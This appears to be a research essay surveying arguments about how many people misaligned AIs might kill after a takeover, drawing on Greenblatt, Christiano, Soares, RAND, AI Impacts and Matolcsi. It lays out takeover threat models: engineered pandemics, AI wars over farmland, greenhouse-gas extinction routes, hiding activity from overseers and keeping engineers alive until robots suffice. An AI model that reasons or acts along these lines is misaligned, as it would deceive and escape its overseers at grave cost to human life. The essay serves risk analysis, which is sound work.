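In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI's plan to take over might also be more likely to succeed if it killed large numbers of people. For example, an engineered pandemic could disable the governments and armies that would otherwise resist. Failed attempts could kill many people too, and having more rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from a pandemic. An AI that took over without gaining complete control might also kill most of the survivors to make itself safer.

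Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would have fewer other ways to be confident of winning. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in a 2023 reply to Soares, saying that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, while a very powerful one could make itself safe from people with almost no effort.

Conquerors seldom kill everyone, though. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post by the Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, a country of 9 million that surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The post reasonably argues from this example that an AI could take control without killing many people. But then a wish for power doesn't by itself explain billions of deaths. Greenblatt adds that an AI might avoid killing people to keep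 human allies for a while.

However, the occupiers of the Netherlands had a use for Dutch workers and factories. An AI with enough robots would have less reason to accept a surrender. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

### When AIs fight each other

Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If a single AI controls everything, it loses almost nothing by taking a few days to protect the places where people live, because the resources will still be there. But if two AIs are fighting over those resources, a few days might decide which of them gets nearly everything.

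A delay of a few days matters more when the two sides are growing faster. Suppose each side's industry doubles every ten days, the fastest rate that Binder estimated for plastic solar panels. A side that falls five days behind will have about 30% less industry than its enemy for as long as the race continues. If industry doubles every ten months, the same delay leaves it about 1% behind. A race to build more machines therefore endangers people most when growth is extremely fast, although a few days could also matter in a slower race if one side were about to attack.

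AIs in such a war might kill people even if they would all rather not. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and each values keeping people alive as much as 1 unit. If both leave the farmland alone, they get 50 units each and people live, which is worth 51 to each AI. If only one takes the farmland, it also wins some of the other's territory, leaving it with 60 units and the other with 40, and people starve. If both take it, they get 50 units each and people starve.

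Each AI does better by taking the farmland whatever the other does. It gets 60 instead of 51 if the other leaves the farmland alone, and 50 instead of 40 if the other takes it. So both take it and get 50 each, although both would have preferred the 51 they would get if neither did. Redwood Research's notes give this kind of industrial race as one reason why a little concern for people might not save them.

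The AIs could avoid this by making an enforceable agreement. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought AIs would probably cooperate against people, much as colonial powers conquered other countries while constantly fighting one another. Another saw no reason why AIs would cooperate more easily with one another than with humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated readily, but they were all working on the same test for the same company. An agreement would also protect people only if somebody asked for that, and the AIs could divide up the world peacefully without including humans in the negotiations.

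Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, and he thinks this is where he and Christiano differ. If Soares is right, there would be little time for an industrial race, so Christiano's main route would be less likely. But a short war could still be very deadly, for example if one AI released a virus to kill the people who ran its rival's power stations.

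### Preferences about people

An AI might also have preferences that conflict with people's survival. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, one that is too impatient to delay its expansion into space, and one that doesn't like humans very much. Only the last is hostile. The first would still compete with people for resources, but an asteroid would not be an acceptable substitute for the Earth.

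Greenblatt thinks training could produce preferences about people because so much of it involves people. But he considers an active wish to kill them unlikely, because an AI that thought carefully about its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive at the time. He also mentions that an AI might kill people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them, which would be strategic rather than hostile.

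An AI could kill people because it liked something about them. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as sparing us. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that fills its world with crude simulated people who constantly praise its work. The people who inspired the simulations would still die, even though this AI is neither indifferent nor hostile.

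### Christiano's ranking

Christiano concluded that an AI which "literally doesn't care at all" might kill people incidentally for resources, but that this was a less likely cause of human deaths than war between AIs, violence during a takeover, or other AI preferences. He reasoned that an AI in control of everything would gain very little by killing people, and guessed that the gain was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

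With so little at stake, even a slight preference for or against keeping people alive would decide whether an AI killed them. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology on which one could be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it. So he thinks complete indifference is fairly unlikely.

Soares replied that he was only explaining why an AI would kill people if it were indifferent to them. He acknowledged that someone must still show that AIs are likely to be indifferent, and said he hadn't thought much about the details of what would happen to people. He has a good case on the narrower question, because an indifferent AI would kill people for even a tiny gain if it had no reason not to. But another participant pointed out that even an indifferent AI might have a reason to keep people alive,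 since they could be useful for science or trade. The AI might also be unsure how other powerful beings would respond if it killed people.

Greenblatt ranks the causes differently, attributing more than half of the risk of extinction after a takeover (15 of about 25 percentage points) to industrial expansion. Part of the difference comes from how he and Christiano classify the same deaths. If people starved because several AIs were racing to build factories, Greenblatt would blame industrial expansion and Christiano would blame conflict. Greenblatt also counts harm from an impatient AI's expansion under industry, while Christiano lists impatience among the other preferences. Both rankings are personal judgments, and as Axios notes, there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI will kill off humanity.

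### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

Killing everybody would be hard for an AI, whatever its motive. RAND, an American think tank, published a study of the problem in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

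An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

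The most serious threat came from heat. A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people to live. That is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year. Carbon dioxide itself wouldn't be enough, since people could move to the poles.

The RAND team does list intent among the necessary conditions. To cause extinction, an AI would need all of the following:

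- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. According to the RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

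This conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that an AI could destroy humanity through indifference, because an AI could intend to kill everyone without hating anyone. It might, for example, fear that people would build a rival. Critch and Tsimerman likewise sort their scenarios by whether anyone means to kill, and they count a catastrophe as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some of the victims. In one of their intentional scenarios, AIs kill people only for resources, harvesting them and the rest of the living world for building materials and fuel.

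RAND's quoted conclusion also covers only the three methods it examined, which people usually think of as weapons or disasters. It doesn't cover industrial waste heat or the loss of all farmland, which are the main ways an indifferent AI might kill people as a side effect. According to The Sociable, RAND argued that greenhouse gases couldn't cause extinction unintentionally because an AI would have to hide its activity from human observers. An AI that had already taken over would not need to hide. Chipmakers already use some very strong greenhouse gases. The amounts are many thousands of times smaller than RAND's scenario requires, but an industry that kept doubling could conceivably release enough as waste.

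Vermeer's remark about the poles also applies to the waste-heat argument. With 11°C of warming, most people would probably die, but some might survive in Greenland or Antarctica. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, machines would have to keep heating it well after most people had died.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a more capable AI needn't limit itself to three methods, and that once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked. This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single attack that has to succeed before people can respond. But an AI with complete and secure control would no longer need to kill people to protect itself, so it would need some other motive, such as wanting their land.

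Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so their work can't rank the motives. It does show that an AI that killed billions of people to win a war could easily leave survivors.

### An AI that needs the power station staff

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing to a very capable AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that if this happened today, the AI would soon stop running too. Its computers need electricity from power stations that people run and repair. Its processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. The RAND report likewise says that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough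 people died.

A very intelligent AI might be able to work out how to do all this itself, but until it had tried, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with good hands wouldn't solve the problem, since most people have good hands and can't make a processor. AI Impacts also doubts that an AI could practise in secret, because people would notice a machine running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice that its goals were wrong. It also thinks it would be harder for an AI to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills than to win over a smaller group of its choosing.

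The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, because otherwise it would not need to survive for long. AI Impacts acknowledges this and replies that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize resources. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it next week might have little to lose.

A reader of the post complained, fairly it seems, that its author hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and had missed some obvious partial solutions. The AI could stockpile chips, or kill most people but keep the engineers and enough farmers to feed them. An AI that could run power stations but not chip factories would still have working processors for several years after the last engineer died, though fewer each year. Dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone suddenly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would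 kill billions.

This protection ends when machines can do every job the AI's survival depends on, including repairing the machines. The AI may not need to practise these jobs in secret, because companies have good commercial reasons to automate power stations and factories openly, and would presumably announce a chip factory run entirely by robots.

The industrial explosion that Binder describes would need almost exactly this degree of automation. By the time solar panels threatened to cover the farmland, the AI would probably have stopped needing people. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about harvesting the living world, the AIs win a war and keep the survivors comfortable while building an economy that runs on robots. The survivors can no longer investigate and don't notice. The AIs begin harvesting once the robots are ready.

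### Comparing the motives

A single catastrophe could involve several of these motives in turn. An AI might kill many people to win, keep some alive as workers, and take the survivors' land once it had robots to replace them. Strategic reasons for killing get weaker as people lose the ability to interfere, so an AI acting on them could kill billions and still leave a few villages alone. Industrial expansion doesn't depend on whether people can interfere, so it could eventually reach the villages too. Competition for resources is therefore probably not the most likely reason for most of the deaths, but it is one of the better explanations of why nobody would be left.

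| Route | Motive | What the AI must be able to do | Does indifference alone produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people incidentally for resources | To use land, energy or equipment that people need | Take nearly everything people live on and run industry without them | Yes, if the AI has this power, gains from using it and has no practical reason to spare people |
| Removing people who might build a rival | To prevent a second superintelligence | Kill people before they can respond, and manage without them | No. The AI must also find killing easier than monitoring people or taking their chips |
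| Killing to win or keep power | To break resistance or remove a remaining threat | Use weapons or disease on a large scale and survive the disruption | No. People must be strong enough to threaten the AI |
| War between AIs | To avoid falling behind an enemy | Control enough industry or weapons to fight another AI | No. It needs rivals that can't make an enforceable agreement, and it could happen even if they cared a little about people |
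| Preferences about people | To harm, alter or replace people, or to have the Earth in particular | Overcome human resistance | No. The AI needs a particular preference that conflicts with people's survival |

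## What it would cost to leave people alive

An AI in secure control of everything might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, but that would depend on how much it had to give up. Writers on the subject have measured this loss in sunlight and in time.

### The price in sunlight

Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm. To spare the Earth, it has to let through the light that would otherwise have reached the planet. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

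πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output.

That is the minimum loss, because the Earth moves and the collectors have their own orbits. A permanent gap as wide as the planet along the Earth's whole orbit would let through R/d of the light, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times the minimum. Collectors that turned edge-on as they passed in front of the Earth would avoid most of this loss.

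These calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the band would have to be wide enough for people on Earth to see the Sun's whole face, and it would let through about 0.7% of the light. Nearly all of that light would miss the Earth, and more collectors farther out could catch it. The AI could therefore bring the loss close to half a billionth of the Sun's light, but it would have to design the swarm with the Earth in mind.

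In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that the living world would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. This may be wrong, because the solar collectors would have to shed their waste heat as infrared light. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now and might stay warm. But plants can't grow on infrared light, so people would starve.

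Keeping people alive takes much less energy than lighting the whole planet. Human bodies use about 800 billion watts in total, as Yudkowsky notes in the thread that MIRI republished. That energy comes from food, and a good wheat field turns only about 0.2% of the sunlight it receives into food energy. Growing enough wheat for everyone would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁴ watts of light, roughly a trillionth of the Sun's output.

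Keeping people alive would take a much larger share of the AI's resources if it had not yet left the Earth. At 8 tonnes of wheat per hectare, growing one person's calories takes about 275 square metres of good farmland. Eight billion people would need 2.2 million square kilometres, which is about the area of Saudi Arabia, or 1.5% of the world's land. The AI would also have to keep the climate suitable for growing wheat.

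### The price in time

An AI that left people alive would probably lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it gave up. Taking care not to ruin the Earth would make it expand into space a little later, so it would reach fewer galaxies.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. The loss could be larger if alien civilisations are expanding towards us and would take whatever the AI did not reach first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have conquered the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million.

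The table converts both rates into parts per trillion, so that 1,000 is a billionth.

| Delay | No expanding aliens | Aliens 100 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.5 | 27 |
| One month | 17 | 830 |
| One year | 200 | 10,000 |

Matolcsi's upper limit may be slightly too low. If aliens surrounded us at that distance and both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay would move the frontier half a light year closer to us. The AI would then lose about one part in 33 million, which would triple the figures in the last column.

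Paul Christiano estimated in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, which fits most of the table. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by something "more like a month than a year", or by hours or days on the views common at MIRI, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt, in notes that Redwood Research published, estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources. The loss would stay that small even for a full year's delay if no aliens are expanding, but if they are, a month's delay would lose the AI most of a billionth.

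Whether a month is long enough depends on when the AI provides for people. Suppose it waits until its industry is 100 times as large as all human industry today, then devotes 1% of it, the equivalent of today's entire industry, to shelters and farms for people. This would set it back by about 0.015 of a doubling, or between four and five days if its industry doubles every ten months. The simple formula used earlier for industrial heat gives only about 1°C of warming from waste heat at this stage. If the AI waited for another three or four doublings, it would also have to protect people from a fatally hot climate.

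Under a month seems a reasonable guess for putting people in shelters, although moving 8 billion people might take longer than building the shelters. Keeping the Earth livable could take longer still, because the AI would have to limit its industry here while it built new industry elsewhere.

### A price nobody has to pay

These amounts are so small that some people find them reassuring. Yudkowsky wrote his thread in reply to effective accelerationists, who want developers to build AI as fast as possible. He says they commonly claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

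His reply compares the AI with Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion at the time. If an AI could collect all the Sun's light, leaving Earth its share would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but being rich isn't enough to make him do it.

People might offer the AI something in return. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. It isn't enough for Arnault to want a cookie, or even to value it at more than $77, because he can buy the same cookie for much less elsewhere. (Comparative advantage doesn't help either, since it can't guarantee that people's work is worth more to the AI than their sunlight.)

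In a later explanation, which MIRI reprints, Yudkowsky says he meant only a narrow point and wasn't claiming that Arnault never does any good. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if he gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

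This argument succeeds against the claim that size alone will save people, but it applies only to an AI with no interest in people's survival. Christiano's reply to Soares is about AIs with a little interest in it. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's income is only about $100 a year, and that most societies would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

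### Traces of training

Training could give an AI a slight preference for keeping people alive. AI systems learn from large amounts of human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. Even if this training failed to give an AI the right goals, it might leave the AI with some concern for people among its many other wants. Christiano, who expects an AI's preferences to be messy, could see the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

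A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular. It wouldn't want to create people if there weren't any, but it would avoid trampling on those who already existed. This is roughly how many humans treat a bird's nest when they mow around it, even though they wouldn't build one themselves.

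Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives once it is extremely capable and has thought its values through, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. Another commenter suggests this is because an AI may value something that goes along with human welfare while its abilities are limited, such as people saying they are pleased. A much more capable AI could find ways to get the same thing without the welfare.

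Soares gives the example of horses, some of which survived after cars replaced them because people liked having them around. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but only if it liked them more than anything else it could build from the same material, including the improved imitation of people that Soares expects.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as slight concern. The AI would have to care about these particular people, in a way they would accept, and nobody has shown that such a precise concern is easier to instil when it is weak. Even a trillionth part of an AI's concern may therefore be harder to get by accident than it sounds.

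### Buyers elsewhere

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else would pay for them. Redwood Research's notes suggest that an AI expanding through space could meet aliens who would pay for humans to be alive. That possibility would give the AI a reason to preserve people in advance, much as someone with no interest in stamps might keep an old collection to sell.

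Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. He leaves this out of his basic argument because people who ask why an AI would kill them usually want to know why it wouldn't leave them alone or trade with them. Another participant suggests that alien buyers might be more likely than a kind AI because there could be many alien civilisations, and only some of them would have to care.

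A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives trade with aliens only a 5–10% chance of saving people. In this reader's view, the aliens would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else. The reader doubts that aliens would care in this way, even if they were kind in general.

A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. If the universe is large enough, or if quantum mechanics implies many branching worlds, humans may have kept control of AI in some places. They could give some of their resources to whatever their own AIs valued, on condition that AIs like the one here spare their humans. Christiano takes such arguments seriously when sparing humans would take so few resources. Soares says that a related idea, in which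 an agent cooperates because similar agents elsewhere probably reason the same way, has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

### The chance of being in a simulation

Matolcsi makes the most detailed proposal of this kind. He imagines that humans build an AI that shares their values and then settle a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.

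When an AI takes over inside a simulation, its makers watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people free, and change its own code so that it won't harm them for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. The makers reveal themselves to an AI that passes and give it ten real planets, while one that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

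An AI that takes over the real world would face the same choice without knowing which case it was in. Suppose it wants paperclips, and sparing the Earth means giving up one planet's worth. If p is the probability that it is in one of these simulations, it should spare people when

10p > 1 − p

which is true if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A larger reward lowers the threshold. If the makers paid 1,000 times what the AI gave up, a probability of one in 1,000 would be enough.

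Matolcsi accepts that delay could be a greater loss to the AI than one planet. He thinks the simulators could compensate it for this too, because even his higher estimate of the loss is only one part in 100 million for a year's delay. He expects that enough people would contribute a fraction of one part in ten million because they care about their friends and families.

In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares objects that humanity's fate may already be practically settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, he says, the survivors in other branches couldn't secure a single star for people here, even by offering everything they had. With 15 billion reachable galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, the number of stars multiplied by the chance of 75 lucky tosses is about 0.04, which supports his claim. Matolcsi replies that the odds are surely not that bad, and that the simulators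 don't have to descend from us, since any civilisation enough like ours could run the simulations.

Soares also doubts that successful humans would want to spend their resources this way. Matolcsi points out that they wouldn't all have to, and says he would contribute himself.

The proposal has other weaknesses, most of which Matolcsi lists. An AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different aims, that it gave up guessing what they wanted. Its goals might be so horrible that nobody would agree to reward it. Like many sensible people, it might also refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen. The argument also offers people little protection during the takeover itself, when the AI could be in a hurry and a faster victory might be worth far more to it than a few planets.

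Some AIs would find the offer more tempting than a paperclip maximiser would. An AI that cared only about its own survival would have hardly any use for an extra planet, but it would lose a great deal if someone switched it off, so even a small chance of being watched could give it a good reason to behave.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combines these considerations into the most complete estimate so far. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive will die on average, and humanity will have about a 25% chance of going extinct.

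He first estimates the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from either their own preferences or trade, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then allows for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, for which the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. That brings his estimate to about 25%.

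The table shows how Redwood Research's notes divide the risk.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

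The last row combines the 25% chance that everyone dies with the remaining 75%, in which about 35% of people die on average.

He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human dies because of it within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them so much against their will that they are no longer the same. He also counts them as dead if an AI copies their minds into a computer without their consent, unless they would be content with this after thinking it over.

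Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He also says most people should act much the same whether they expect 25% or 90% of people to die, since losing control of the future would be terrible either way. The figures are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

The assumption that matters most is Greenblatt's 85% chance that AIs would care at least slightly about keeping people alive. The reader who doubted that aliens would pay puts that chance at no more than 10–15%, including motives from trade. The reader gives only about 1% to a preference left over from training, arguing that an AI willing to take over wouldn't have learned human values that well. If we put 12% into Greenblatt's calculation and leave out his allowance for larger motives, a small motive would stop industrial expansion from killing most people in only about 10% of takeovers.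 Most people would die from it in the other 90%, compared with 25% on his own figures.

Levin, responding in 2026, doubts that the death toll would fall in the middle of the range and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. An average of 50% could reflect either a chance of each extreme or an outcome in which half of humanity survives. But Greenblatt gives a good deal of weight to outcomes in between, and these are hard to explain if people who fought back would either win or lose completely.

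### Slight care and a slight share

Another objection is that an AI could care slightly about people without being willing to give up a tiny share of its resources for them. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 15 galaxies. An AI that preferred people alive, other things being equal, might still think 15 galaxies far too much to give up for one planet.

The sceptical reader's example is an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from 8 million stars. It would therefore give up the whole solar system to avoid killing them.

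But if a year's delay loses three galaxies with 100 billion stars each, the AI loses 8 million stars in about 14 minutes. It would wait about that long for people to get into shelters, but it would not wait a month.

The AI in this example adds up points, so its care for people stays the same however much it could gain elsewhere. Greenblatt measures care as a share of resources, which suits a different kind of AI. For example, an AI might give up its last few galaxies quite easily if it gained less and less from each extra one, had a rule against killing, or kept part of its resources for each thing it cared about. Humans often behave in these ways, and Christiano's examples of what societies would pay for depend on this, but it is unclear whether an AI would behave similarly.

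If a billionth of an AI's concern is enough to save people, an equally small preference could also lead it to kill them or turn them into something it likes better. An AI whose messy training left it slightly fond of people might well have also picked up a slight desire to improve them.

### When a slight preference fails

Greenblatt's 20% covers three ways in which an AI could care slightly about people and still let industrial expansion kill them.

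An impatient AI might not accept even a short delay to spare people. According to Redwood Research's notes, a small motive to spare them could fail if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than one millionth of the total value by its own standards. An AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose 0.08% of the total value by starting a month late, about 50 million times what it would lose from galaxies moving out of reach during that month. Even if it discounted the future by only 0.0012% a year, it would lose one millionth of the total value.

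Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs would also be less likely to take over, because a takeover takes time and an AI that wanted things soon might prefer to make a deal with humans. This is persuasive for an AI that discounts the future by 50% a year, but hardly for one that discounts it by 1%. The second AI would be patient by human standards, since economists commonly assume that people discount the future faster than that.

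Races between AIs can also override a slight preference for leaving people alive, as in the earlier example of two AIs that both take the farmland. In a race, the AI compares the delay from leaving people alive with its rival's lead instead of with the whole reachable universe.

The remaining possibility is that an AI cares slightly about people, understands that it does, and never acts on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take very few resources. A company may poison a pond, even though all its directors would regret it, because checking the pond was nobody's job. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely for an AI that is reorganising a planet and has plenty of attention to spare.

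None of this applies to killing during the takeover. An AI that might lose everything wouldn't accept even a slightly higher risk of defeat to spare people if their survival were only a billionth of what it cared about. Greenblatt therefore expects that only a strong motive would prevent many of those deaths.

### The Earth, shelters or software

An AI could spare people in several ways, with very different results for them. It could leave the Earth habitable, ruin the Earth but keep people in shelters with artificial light and farms, or scan their brains and run the results as software, if that is possible.

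| What the AI saves | What it has to do | Greenblatt's guess at the price |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Limit heat, pollution and the use of land | Probably under a billionth of its resources |
| People in shelters | Build the shelters and move people into them before the Earth becomes unlivable | Less than saving the Earth |
| People as software | Scan everyone's brain before they die | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

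An AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might therefore do so only in ways that take fewer resources. Greenblatt says that such an AI could still boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people alive in a shelter. The argument that a slightly kind AI would probably spare humanity therefore doesn't imply that life would go on much as before.

People disagree most about whether someone has survived when that person has been turned into software. Greenblatt doesn't count the change as death if people agree to it, though an AI that was about to boil the oceans could get almost anyone to agree. Soares doesn't rule out that humanity ends up in an alien zoo or running on a spare asteroid, but he says he knows of no plausible outcome in which people continue without first going through something he would squarely call death. An AI could also scan people and never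 run the scans, which would take even fewer resources but wouldn't help the people in storage unless someone bought the scans.
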